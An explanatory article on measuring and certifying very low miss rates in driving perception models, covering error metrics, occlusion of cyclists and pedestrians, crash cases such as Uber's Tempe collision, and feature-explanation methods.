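# Certifying very low error rates in safety-critical perception models

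## What does a perception model do, and what counts as an error?

A perception model is a learned model that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In a self-driving car, or an ordinary car with automatic emergency braking, the input is camera images, often combined with data from lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar (which uses radio waves). The output is a list of nearby objects: a car 40 metres ahead, a pedestrian on the left kerb, a cyclist crossing from the right. Other software brakes and steers according to that list. If the cyclist is missing from it, the car will not brake for her, so the people who build, approve or share the road with such cars have reason to want assurance that omissions are extremely rare. Giving that assurance is harder than building a model that scores well in tests, partly because "error rate" and "certify" each have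 several meanings.

A cyclist rides out from behind a parked van into the path of a car. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has a track test for a similar situation. In its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a dummy cyclist emerges from behind parked vehicles at 10 km/h while the car under test approaches at between 10 and 60 km/h. If the edge of the van is 2 metres from the car's path, a cyclist riding at 10 km/h reaches that path in about 0.7 seconds. A car doing 50 km/h, or 14 metres per second, travels 10 metres in that time.

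### From the sensors to the brakes

A test car that Uber ran in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Sensors like these deliver data in frames, perhaps 20 a second. For each frame, a detector, the part of the perception model that locates and classifies objects, proposes far more boxes than there are objects. According to *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020), a typical proposal contains the corners of the box, a probability for each class (car, cyclist and so on) and, in some designs, a score between 0 and 1 for whether the box holds any object. The software then discards every proposal whose confidence falls below a threshold, and where several boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest confidence.

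The threshold affects how early the detector reports the cyclist. Suppose the best box on her scores 0.15 while only her front wheel shows, 0.4 once half of her has cleared the van, and 0.9 when all of her is in view. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector does not report her until she is almost in front of the car. At 0.3 it reports her several frames earlier, but it also reports more signposts and litter bins as cyclists.

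A tracker links the detections from successive frames into one object with a position, a velocity and a history, and keeps that object through short runs of missed detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a tracker that drops an object only after nine consecutive missed frames. In its scenario, the car is approaching a stopped car, and five further misses lead to a crash. Finally, the planner predicts where each tracked object will go and chooses the car's speed and path accordingly.

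The Tempe car shows how this chain can break after the detector has found something. On the night of 18 March 2018 it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In the NTSB's reconstruction, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the classification switched repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle. At each switch the software stopped using her tracking history, so it predicted that she would stay put or travel along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then held back emergency braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. The system would still have scored fairly well on a count of the frames in which it reported some object where the woman was. The NTSB determined that the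 probable cause was the failure of the human operator, who was looking at her phone, to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

### Misses, false alarms and overlap

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni et al., 2020) distinguishes four kinds of perception error. A false negative, or miss, is a real object that the detector does not report. A false positive, or false alarm, is a reported object that is not there. The other two errors are assigning the wrong class to an object and getting its position, size or speed wrong. For safety, a late report can be as bad as none, so a miss here means a failure to report a real object in time.

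Counting misses requires a rule for when a reported box matches a real object. The usual rule uses intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the scoring page of the KITTI driving benchmark, requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists.

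Suppose a cyclist is partly hidden behind a parked van. Human annotators draw a box around the whole cyclist, 100 pixels wide, and the detector draws one of the same height around the 45 pixels that are visible. The overlap is 45%, so the benchmark records a miss, and also a false alarm because the detector's box matches nothing, although a planner could have braked in response to that box. Distance rules cause similar problems. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, match objects whose centres lie within 2 metres of each other, and they note that a detection 2.1 metres off counts as a miss even where a planner could cope with it. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) argues that what a planner needs to know is how much clearance it has.

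Once the matching is done, two ratios summarise the result:

- precision = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + false alarms)
- recall = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + misses)

Recall is therefore one minus the miss rate. For example, in a test on orchard photographs in *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), one detector found 1,445 apples, missed 66 and reported 745 that were not there, which gives a recall of 96% and a precision of 66%. Nobody can count the places in a photograph where a detector correctly reported nothing, so accuracy in the textbook sense, correct answers divided by all answers, is undefined for a detector.

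Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. *TRUE-Colon* (2026), which tests detectors that look for polyps in colonoscopy video, reports that one model had 72% recall and 40% precision at a threshold of 0.2, and 65% recall and 58% precision at a threshold tuned to that model. Which setting is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *CAppleNet* (2026), a fruit-inspection system, uses a low threshold of 0.15 partly because a missed landmark is worse for it than an occasional false alarm. The same reasoning seems to favour a low threshold for detecting cyclists, though one set too low would make the car brake when nothing is in its way.

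Lowering the threshold does not prevent every miss, however. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), some models still missed pedestrians in the foreground at a threshold of 0.01. The highest usable threshold also varied greatly between training runs of the same design, so a value that suits one trained model may not suit another. These results are a reason to be cautious about mean average precision, the score that most benchmarks publish. It summarises performance over a range of thresholds, but a car on the road has to run at one, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes.

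### Why an error rate needs a unit

Suppose a manufacturer says its detector is "99.9% accurate" on cyclists, meaning that it misses the cyclist in 0.1% of the frames in which one is in view. Converting this into something a road user would care about requires more facts, which are invented here. The camera takes 20 frames a second, and the car averages 20 miles per hour. It has ten encounters with cyclists an hour, each lasting 10 seconds. Each encounter therefore spans 200 frames, so a cyclist is in view in 2,000 frames an hour. The detector misses the cyclist in two of those, or one frame every ten miles.

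If the manufacturer had divided by all 72,000 frames in the hour, the same two misses would have given an accuracy of 99.997%. By that measure, a detector that never reported a cyclist would still be right in 97% of frames.

Even with the denominator settled, the frame rate leaves open how the misses fall. The same 0.1% is compatible with very different risks:

| How the missed frames fall | Encounters affected | Average driving time between events | Average distance between events |
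|---|---|---|---|
| Singly and at random | 18% have at least one missed frame | half an hour | 10 miles |
| In runs of 40 frames (2 seconds) | 1 in 200 | 20 hours | 400 miles |
| In whole encounters (10 seconds) | 1 in 1,000 | 100 hours | 2,000 miles |

An average over frames also gives more weight to easy cases. A cyclist riding ahead in plain view appears in 200 frames, while the one who emerges from behind the van appears in about 14 before she reaches the car's path. A detector that missed all 14 of those frames once in every seven hours of driving, but made no other errors, could still score 99.9% on this average.

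How long a miss lasts matters because the car needs distance to stop. At 14 metres per second, the car travels 0.7 metres during a single missed frame, and the tracker will normally keep track of the object through the gap. In two seconds the car travels 28 metres. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) puts the stopping distance from that speed at roughly 20 metres for a car that brakes hard and 30 for one that brakes gently, so a two-second miss can use up all the distance the car needed to stop. For the gently braking car, the worst place to miss a stationary obstacle is 30 metres ahead, because the car would hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even if the detector reported it.

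Piazzoni and colleagues used simulation to test how the duration of missed detections affects collisions. They replaced the perception stage of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a generator of artificial errors that made the vehicle ahead vanish from the object list for varying lengths of time. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. With short enough gaps, the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate. In a second experiment, the simulated detector found a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker kept losing the link between frames and treating the pedestrian as a new object. As the chance of such a loss approached one half, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. The cyclist behind the van resembles the jaywalker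 more than the car ahead, because she too enters the path from the side, so brief interruptions may be more dangerous in her case than the car-following result suggests.

Many perception errors have no consequence. Kaul and colleagues estimated how hard a car would have had to brake for each object missed by any of three perception systems, and how much speed it would have lost to each false alarm. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. Among the rest, one system reported a phantom object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds, which would have slowed the car needlessly by a cumulative 26 km/h. Another failed for about 16 seconds to report a real vehicle in the car's own lane, though this would have called for only moderate braking because both vehicles were slowing to a stop in the recording. The method probably overcounts critical misses because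 it ignores lanes. On one dataset, about 90% of the critical misses of cars involved cars outside the path of travel. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates that 19.9% of severe perception errors in highway driving could become failures of the vehicle. This figure assumes that misses are equally likely at all speeds, and it would change with a different mix of traffic.

The unit for an error rate should depend on how harm arises. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a standard work on safety-critical computing, recommends a rate per hour for a system in continuous control and a probability of failure per demand for one that acts only in an emergency. Civil aviation usually sets its limit at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, but the paper suggests that a rate per flight may be more sensible for flight controls, because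 the danger is concentrated at take-off and landing. By the same logic, the natural unit for a model that detects cyclists is the encounter with a cyclist. Multiplying the error rate per encounter by the number of encounters per hour or per mile then gives the rate per hour or per mile.

That number and the miss rate both depend on where and when the car drives. Engineers therefore tie any claim to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. According to the NTSB, Uber's domain in Tempe consisted of routes that the company had mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph, and it included night driving but excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. If Uber had measured its miss rate only by day, the result would have been weak evidence of how the system performed at night, when the crash happened.

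### Three meanings of "certify"

In law, certifying means approving. The European Union's vehicle approval regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) defines type-approval as the procedure by which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the relevant administrative provisions and technical requirements. Those requirements need not include a miss rate, and the certificate provides information about misses only to the extent that the requirements cover them.

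Certifying an error rate means making a statistical claim, such as that, with 95% confidence, the detector misses fewer than one cyclist in 10,000 encounters. One in 10,000 is an upper confidence bound, the highest rate still compatible with the test results at the chosen level of confidence. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* provides a statistical guarantee of this kind by using labelled images to choose the detector's threshold so that a specified error stays below a chosen level. However, one of the error measures available for choosing the threshold compares only the number of reported boxes with the number of real objects, so a false detection could offset a missed cyclist. The method considers position only in a later step. The guarantee also does not carry over to conditions different from those in which the threshold was chosen. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*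 (2026) makes this point about two earlier studies that tuned thresholds on familiar data and applied them to unfamiliar data, where most of one detector's errors were misses.

Mathematicians and computer scientists use "certified" to mean proved. A certified detector in this sense has a stated property for every input in a defined set, such as all the images made by changing each pixel's brightness in a given photograph by at most a small amount. Because the proof covers every input in the set, the guarantee has no confidence level. The proof does not cover inputs outside the set, and there is no obvious way to define the set of all images of cyclists emerging from behind vans.

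A car can hold one kind of certificate without the others, and it can be safe with none. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish achieving a required level of dependability from validating it, which means gaining confidence that the system has reached that level. They think validation is more often the problem beyond the state of the art. Two detectors may each miss one cyclist in a million encounters. If engineers have tested one on a thousand encounters and the other on ten million, a cyclist is equally safe in front of either, but only the larger test could justify claiming that error rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later put more weight on this uncertainty in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, arguing that such a claim is never known for certain to be true and so should come with a stated degree of confidence.

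A car can pass Euro NCAP's hidden-cyclist test without showing that its detector rarely misses. The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform over a grid of six speeds and five points of impact, and the laboratory checks a random selection, normally three runs in the standard range and two in the extended range. Five runs may be enough for a consumer rating, but a detector that misses one such cyclist in twenty would pass all five about 77% of the time, assuming that each miss means a failed run and that the runs are independent.

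## Why do detectors miss partly hidden cyclists?

Detectors miss objects far more often when they are occluded, meaning partly or fully hidden behind something else. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) tested YOLOv8x, a widely used camera detector, on pedestrians from the KITTI dataset. It missed 3% of the pedestrians KITTI's annotators had marked as fully visible and 27% of those marked as largely occluded. Distance may explain some of that gap, because the occluded pedestrians were also farther away (17 metres on average, against 13).

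Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, separate the two effects. Their system uses SAM3, a general-purpose model that outlines whatever kind of object a text prompt names, and then uses lidar to place each object in space. They ran it on nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving, and counted an object as found if the system put a box within 4 metres of it. These are the shares it found, for ten classes together, from cars and pedestrians to traffic cones:

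| Share of the object visible | Within 15 m | 15–30 m | Beyond 30 m | All distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 96% | 87% | 68% | 86% |
| 60–80% | 96% | 85% | 60% | 79% |
| 40–60% | 92% | 79% | 54% | 71% |
| 0–40% | 80% | 59% | 33% | 52% |

Even within 15 metres, the share of objects missed rises from 4% for those in nearly full view to 20% for the most hidden. The system was not trained on labelled 3D boxes, so a purpose-built detector would probably do better overall.

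Older studies found the same pattern. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, had a log-average miss rate of 8% for pedestrians less than 40% occluded and 34% for those 40–80% occluded. This metric averages the miss rate over nine threshold settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022), Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues tested seven detectors on 820 pedestrians with between 0% and 99% of their body surface hidden. Correct detections generally declined once more than half of the person was hidden, though for RetinaNet the decline began at 30%.

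Figures for cyclists are scarcer and less detailed. In *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model*, Mangubat and Gilroy (2025) cite older results on the Tsinghua-Daimler benchmark, which contains 22,161 labelled cyclists in Beijing traffic. The best detectors reached an average precision of about 0.89 in easy cases and did worse as the cases got harder. Mangubat and Gilroy object that annotators judge the degree of occlusion by eye. The categories also differ between datasets. A half-hidden pedestrian counts as heavily occluded in the Caltech benchmark but only moderately occluded in EuroCity Persons, so a miss rate for "heavy occlusion" is hard to interpret without the dataset's definition.

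### Too little left to recognise

*From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of camera systems for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, attributes many failures in crowded scenes to standard models relying on seeing the full body. Some body parts seem to matter more than others. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared how often detectors found pedestrians when a given body part was visible and when it was hidden. For the ALFNet detector, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, the difference in detection rate was about 30 percentage points for ankles and knees but only 4 for the nose. For Cascade R-CNN, a stronger detector, the difference for ankles was about 9 points.

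That may mean detectors are more likely to miss someone standing behind a parked car, which hides the legs first. But a hidden ankle often means that much of the body is hidden too, while a hidden nose may only mean that the person is facing away. Gilroy and colleagues found that detection generally got worse as more of the body was hidden, whether or not the head was visible, which suggests that the amount hidden matters as well as the part. Separating these two effects in a particular model requires methods that examine its internal features.

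Mangubat and Gilroy estimate that the two wheels make up 81% of a bicycle's surface, the frame 17% and the handlebar 1%, although they count each wheel as a solid disc and ignore the gaps between the spokes. They trained a model to detect these parts separately, and on a dataset that combined two sources, it found 43% of the wheels but only 18% of the handlebars. A cyclist passing behind a parked car may show little more than a torso, a head and a handlebar, and the handlebar is the only one of these that distinguishes her from a pedestrian.

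Lidar detectors can also miss objects that are mostly hidden or far away, because these reflect few laser pulses. *AmodalBox* (2026) describes a system that labels lidar data automatically. On the nuScenes dataset, the system found 98.6% of pedestrians with more than 40 lidar points on them but 15.6% of those with five or fewer, who made up 46% of all the pedestrians. A rival system, OpenBox, found 40% of the pedestrians with five or fewer points, but only 79% of its pedestrian detections were correct, compared with 95% for AmodalBox.

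A detector often responds to a partly hidden person, but with too little confidence to pass the threshold. In one image from Gilroy and colleagues, Faster R-CNN found an occluded pedestrian with 88% confidence and produced three false alarms. Another detector, SSD, found the same pedestrian with 22% confidence and produced 83 false alarms. Across the whole test, SSD kept finding most pedestrians up to 60% occlusion, but with roughly 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN. A lower threshold therefore recovers some hidden cyclists but adds false alarms, and how many it adds depends heavily on the detector. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians with no threshold and 61% at a threshold of 0.75, while Cascade R-CNN missed 1% and 11%.

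### Merged boxes and mistaken classes

A detector can also find a cyclist and then lose her when the software discards overlapping boxes as duplicates. Suppose two cyclists ride side by side, and their boxes are the same height, 60 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 15 pixels. The boxes share 45 pixels of a combined width of 75, an overlap of 60%. If the software treats any overlap above 50% as a duplicate, it deletes one cyclist's box.

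*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* reports misses of this kind at a 50% overlap limit, among pedestrians who were less than 40% occluded. A 70% limit would keep the second cyclist in the example, but it would also let through more double reports of single people, which already occurred at 50% for people in unusual poses. Software usually removes duplicates within one class at a time, so the van's box would not normally delete the box of the cyclist behind it. The problem arises mainly in groups. It does less harm while the group stays together, because a car that brakes for one cyclist also avoids the other, but it becomes dangerous when a child riding beside a parent swerves out.

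Cyclists are also hard to detect because a detector has to treat the rider and the bicycle as one road user. EuroCity Persons has separate boxes for the two. A Faster R-CNN trained on both pedestrians and riders had a log-average miss rate of 8.8% for riders when the scoring ignored confusion with similar classes, and 10.8% when it counted such confusion as an error. EuroCity Persons also lists pedestrians leaning on bicycles among the people its detector missed. More recent models still mislabel objects. In Deniz and Koçyiğit's test, SAM3 outlined 79% of bicycles but labelled only 72% correctly.

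A wrong label is less serious than a miss as long as the car brakes for anything in its path. A wrong label matters more when the object is still beside the path, because the planner uses the label to predict where the object will go.

### Rare in training and left out of the score

*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* names hidden heads as a particularly difficult case because street scenes contain few of them, while many people have their legs hidden behind a parked car. It also compares two Faster R-CNN detectors trained with otherwise identical settings, one on pedestrians up to 40% occluded and the other on pedestrians up to 80% occluded. Including the more occluded pedestrians in training lowered the log-average miss rate on that group from 51% to 34%, but raised it on the less occluded ones from 7.4% to 7.9%.

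A shortage of partly hidden cyclists in the training data may matter more than a shortage of cyclists overall. The EuroCity training set contained ten times as many pedestrians as riders, yet a detector trained on it did about equally well on both. Developers can create more hidden examples by masking parts of people in training images. Onyenweaku and colleagues found that this raised their detector's score on KITTI's hard cases by about 4 points but did not improve its score on a second dataset, CityPersons, possibly because artificial masks don't look enough like real vans and hedges.

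Developers have little incentive to work on the most hidden cases, because benchmarks often leave them out. *Imagine the Unseen* (2024) describes the usual scoring for two pedestrian benchmarks, CityPersons and Caltech. The "reasonable" group contains people who are at least 65% visible, the "heavy occlusion" group contains those who are 20–65% visible, and neither includes people less than 20% visible. The occluded test group in EuroCity Persons also excludes people more than 80% hidden. A cut-off is sensible because annotators have to guess where a mostly hidden person's outline runs, and training on such examples may teach a detector to raise many more false alarms.

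When the cyclist rides out from behind the van, the frames excluded from the "reasonable" group come first. A bicycle 1.8 metres long, moving at 10 km/h, takes about 0.65 seconds to clear the van's edge. Less than a fifth of its length is visible for the first 0.13 seconds, and it takes another 0.29 seconds for 65% to be visible. A car doing 50 km/h covers nearly 6 metres in those 0.42 seconds. A detector that performs well only on the "reasonable" group might not report the cyclist until her front wheel is 0.3 seconds from the car's path.

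### Light and orientation

Darkness also removes features, even when nothing blocks the view. In another EuroCity experiment, a detector trained only on daytime images had a log-average miss rate of 14.5% by day and 33.4% at night. One trained on night images had a miss rate of 18.6% at night, so much of the day-night difference came from the training data.

Tests of complete cars also show large differences between day and night. In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu analyses track tests from 2020 supervised by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Eleven cars of model year 2020 approached an adult-sized dummy at 40 km/h on a track with no street lighting and nothing hiding the dummy. In some runs the dummy crossed the road, and in others it stood or walked ahead of the car,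 facing away. Hsu counted the dummy as detected if the car gave a collision warning. Across all runs by the eleven cars, they gave warnings in 92% of daytime runs, 67% of night runs with low beams and 83% of night runs with high beams. Two of the cars together warned in 36 of 37 daytime runs but in none of their 22 runs with low beams.

The dummy's orientation affected some cars strongly, and in opposite directions. By day, one car warned in all 11 runs with a crossing dummy but in only one of five with a dummy facing away. Another gave no warning in six runs with a crossing dummy and warned in all six with one facing away. These differences cancel out across the fleet, where the daytime warning rate was just over 90% for both orientations. A car that gave no warning may still have detected the dummy but determined that a warning was unnecessary. The cars are also older, and each car's results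 come from only a handful of runs. Still, the owner's manuals for six of the eleven cars list occlusion as a condition in which pedestrian detection may fail.

### Three collisions

In the 2018 Tempe crash, perception failed even though the victim was in the open. She was crossing the road away from any crosswalk, and according to the NTSB, the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing in such places. It mispredicted her path partly because of the labels it gave her instead. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would keep to its lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in the car's lane, the label changed from bicycle back to "other", and the software planned to steer around her as if she were stationary. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation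 Report* on the crash, the software could have predicted her path from her observed speed if it had continually recognised her as a pedestrian.

The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's own limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The perception system therefore detected that something was there but failed to classify and track it correctly.

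In other crashes, the cyclist is completely hidden at first, so the detector has nothing to find. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) recreates Euro NCAP scenes in a simulator. When a cyclist came out from behind a wall at an intersection, a car relying on its own sensors avoided the collision in only about 33% of runs. In a scene with a hidden pedestrian, the car could detect the pedestrian only 14% of the time, but it still avoided about 66% of the collisions. A better detector could not see through the wall either, but the car can approach more slowly or receive data from a sensor with a different view.

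On 6 February 2024, a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco collided with a cyclist who, according to the company, had been hidden behind a truck. According to Waymo's statement, reproduced in *Driverless Waymo AV collides with bicyclist in SF accident* (Wessling, 2024), the taxi had stopped at a four-way intersection while a large truck came through from the opposite direction. The taxi moved off when its turn came, and the cyclist, who had been following close behind the truck, then turned left across the taxi's path. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that the car braked heavily once the cyclist was "fully visible", but could not avoid the collision. The cyclist reportedly had minor scratches.

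If this account is right, perception did not fail while the truck blocked the view. But a cyclist who comes out from behind a truck is partly visible before being "fully visible", and in its statement Waymo does not say when the detector first reported the cyclist or how much of the cyclist was in view by then. A late detection while the cyclist was partly visible would be the kind of miss that the occlusion benchmarks measure. The statement is a company's description of its own crash, and it is not enough to rule out such a miss.

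On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel struck a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, says the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying the car braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that the car detected the child immediately and hit the child at a much lower speed than an attentive human driver would have.

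On that account, perception worked, and the SUV had hidden the child until too late. But the car would have stopped just short of the child if it had braked less than a tenth of a second earlier, which is two frames at 20 frames a second. This assumes that it braked at a steady 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. At that rate it needed about 3.6 metres to stop from 17 mph, and it had used about 3.2 when it reached the child. The public accounts do not give the time when the first part of the child came into view, so we cannot tell whether the detector could have gained those two frames.

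NHTSA's investigation, which was still open in June 2026, concerns whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. If the car had been travelling at 12 mph instead of 17 and had started braking at the same point, it would have stopped with more than a metre to spare, even with the same detector.

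## What can explanations of a model's features show about its failures?

Explanation methods trace a model's output back to whatever raised or lowered it. Engineers use them to investigate questions that breaking down misses by occlusion cannot answer, such as whether a detector misses a cyclist because half of her is hidden or because the hidden half contains the wheels. Some methods produce heat maps, which colour the pixels of an image by their effect on a detection. Others produce feature-level explanations, which describe the effect of patterns the model represents internally, such as a wheel or a rider's torso.

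When a cyclist comes out from behind a van, a heat map might be brightest around the front wheel. The map could look much the same whether the detector responded to the wheel's round shape, the dark tyre or the strip of road beneath it. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov et al., 2024) notes that heat maps identify relevant regions but do not explain what happens inside the model. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat et al., 2022) says that a detector's heat map also often resembles the box the detector has already drawn, so it adds little.

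### Heat maps over pixels

Petsiuk and colleagues developed D-RISE, which makes heat maps by hiding random parts of an image and measuring how the detector's output changes. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on a supplier's secret model. The user specifies a target, meaning a box and a class. The software then creates about 5,000 masks, each from a grid of 16 by 16 cells in which every cell has a 50% chance of letting the image through. It enlarges each mask to cover the image, runs the detector on the result and compares every proposed box with the target:

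similarity = overlap of the two boxes × similarity of their class probabilities × objectness score

The calculation omits the objectness score (whether the box holds any object) for detectors that do not produce one. The mask's weight is the highest similarity among the proposals. As an example with invented numbers, a mask that leaves a cyclist's handlebar visible might give 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, and one that covers it 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. The software then multiplies each mask by its weight and adds the results. A pixel is bright if the masks that left it visible tended to preserve the detection.

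D-RISE can also examine a miss, because its target does not have to be something the detector reported. In one image, a detector failed to report a backpack, but the heat map for the missing backpack highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues infer that the straps still counted as evidence for a backpack and that the failure probably came later, for instance when the software removed overlapping boxes. If a half-hidden cyclist similarly produces a bright map and a score just under the threshold, lowering the threshold or changing the rule for removing boxes may let the detector report the cyclist. A map with no bright region would instead suggest that the detector had never learned the necessary features, in which case the developers probably need more training images.

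Petsiuk and colleagues also tested D-RISE on a failure they had created, so they knew its cause. They trained a detector on images in which a coloured dot marked the corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant in empty background, and the heat map correctly highlighted the dot. In another image, the detector mistook a hydrant for a bottle, and the map highlighted the hydrant's top, which looks like a bottle top. On ordinary images without dots, the detector's average precision for hydrants was about 11% lower in relative terms. This is good evidence that D-RISE can find a compact cause, but most real causes are less compact.

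Averaging the maps over many images shows which regions matter most for a whole class. For people, this was the upper body. Hidden ankles had a large effect on some pedestrian detectors. The two findings seem at odds, but they come from different detectors.

D-RISE takes roughly 70 to 170 seconds per image on the hardware Petsiuk and colleagues used. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) describes a method that takes about 2 milliseconds per detection. It uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in each of the model's internal values would change the output, so it requires access to those values. Zhao and Chan also found that D-RISE's maps were noisy and depended on the size of the mask cells. A 16 by 16 grid suited a baseball bat better than a person, so a setting that works for a distant cyclist may not suit a near one.

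### Finding features inside the model

A feature-level explanation starts with the model's activations, the numbers that its internal units output for a given image. In YOLOv6, a camera detector that Dreyer and colleagues studied, one layer has 512 units, which each output a number for every position in a coarse grid over the image. The simplest approach treats each of the 512 units as a separate feature. However, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and information about one thing is often spread over many units. Most methods therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of units that each correspond to one concept.

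If the engineers have a concept in mind, they can use a concept activation vector. For the concept "wheel", they collect image patches with and without wheels, record the model's activations on them, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's weights form the vector, which points from "no wheel" towards "wheel" in the space of activations. The method works only for concepts that the engineers think to test.

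Matrix factorisation does not need such a list. The engineers put the recorded activations in a table A, with one row per image position and one column per unit, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables, A ≈ UV. Each row of V is a direction, and each row of U gives the amount of every direction at one position. If U and V cannot contain negative numbers, the directions can only be added together, so they often resemble parts of objects. A person still has to inspect and name the directions, and Lee and colleagues point out that some may have no clear meaning.

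A sparse autoencoder also finds directions without labels, but it allows only a few to be active at once. It is a small network trained on the activations h of the larger model, and in a common version it computes

z = TopK(W₁(h − b) + c) and ĥ = W₂z + b

Here z is a list of feature strengths, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the tables W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b and c to bring the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. Each column of W₂ is then the direction of one feature. The hope is that the network can describe a scene with few features only if each stands for something specific.

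### Attributing the score to features

A feature can be active without affecting the decision. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) gives an example from a driving model that scores possible paths for the car. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active, presumably because a left turn was possible. But it counted against the path the model chose, which went straight. Engineers therefore need to measure how much each feature contributed to the score.

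With a concept activation vector, that measure is the directional derivative. If f(h) is the detector's cyclist score as a function of the activations h, and v is the wheel vector scaled to length 1, the derivative is ∇f(h) · v, the rate at which the score rises as the activations move towards "wheel". Suppose a layer had only three units, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a wheel vector of (0.8, 0, 0.6). The derivative would be 0.40 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.46, so moving the activations by 0.1 in the wheel direction would raise the score by about 0.046. TCAV, an early method of this kind, reports the share of a class's images for which the derivative is positive. The derivative describes only small changes, so it may not predict the effect of a large one, such as removing a wheel altogether.

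Concept relevance propagation divides up the whole score instead. It starts from the class score of one box and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, each unit i that feeds into it receives a share in proportion to its contribution zᵢⱼ:

relevance passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ ÷ sum of all contributions to j) × Rⱼ

For example, if j has a relevance of 0.4, and a wheel feature contributed 3 to j and a torso feature contributed 1, the wheel feature receives 0.3 and the torso feature 0.1. To show which part of the image activated the wheel feature, the software discards the relevance of all the other features in that layer and passes the wheel feature's relevance down to the pixels.

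Dreyer and colleagues adapted this method to detectors and tested whether its results were faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model uses. They ranked the features behind 100 detections, set them to zero one by one from the top of the ranking, and measured how fast the detection score fell. A better ranking makes the score fall faster. On YOLOv6, rankings by relevance scored between 1.20 and 1.45 on this test, depending on the variant, while rankings by activation scored 1.00 at best. Relevance was also concentrated in fewer features than activation was. Still, even in the most concise variant, it took about 18% of the features to account for 80% of the relevance. At that rate, a layer of 512 features would need about 90.

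A miss is harder to explain because there is no reported box to start from. But the detector has often proposed a suitable box and scored it too low, and engineers can start from that one. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *DExT* with half-trained detectors that did not yet report anything. They explained the output that would become the detection once training was complete.

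### Wheels or road?

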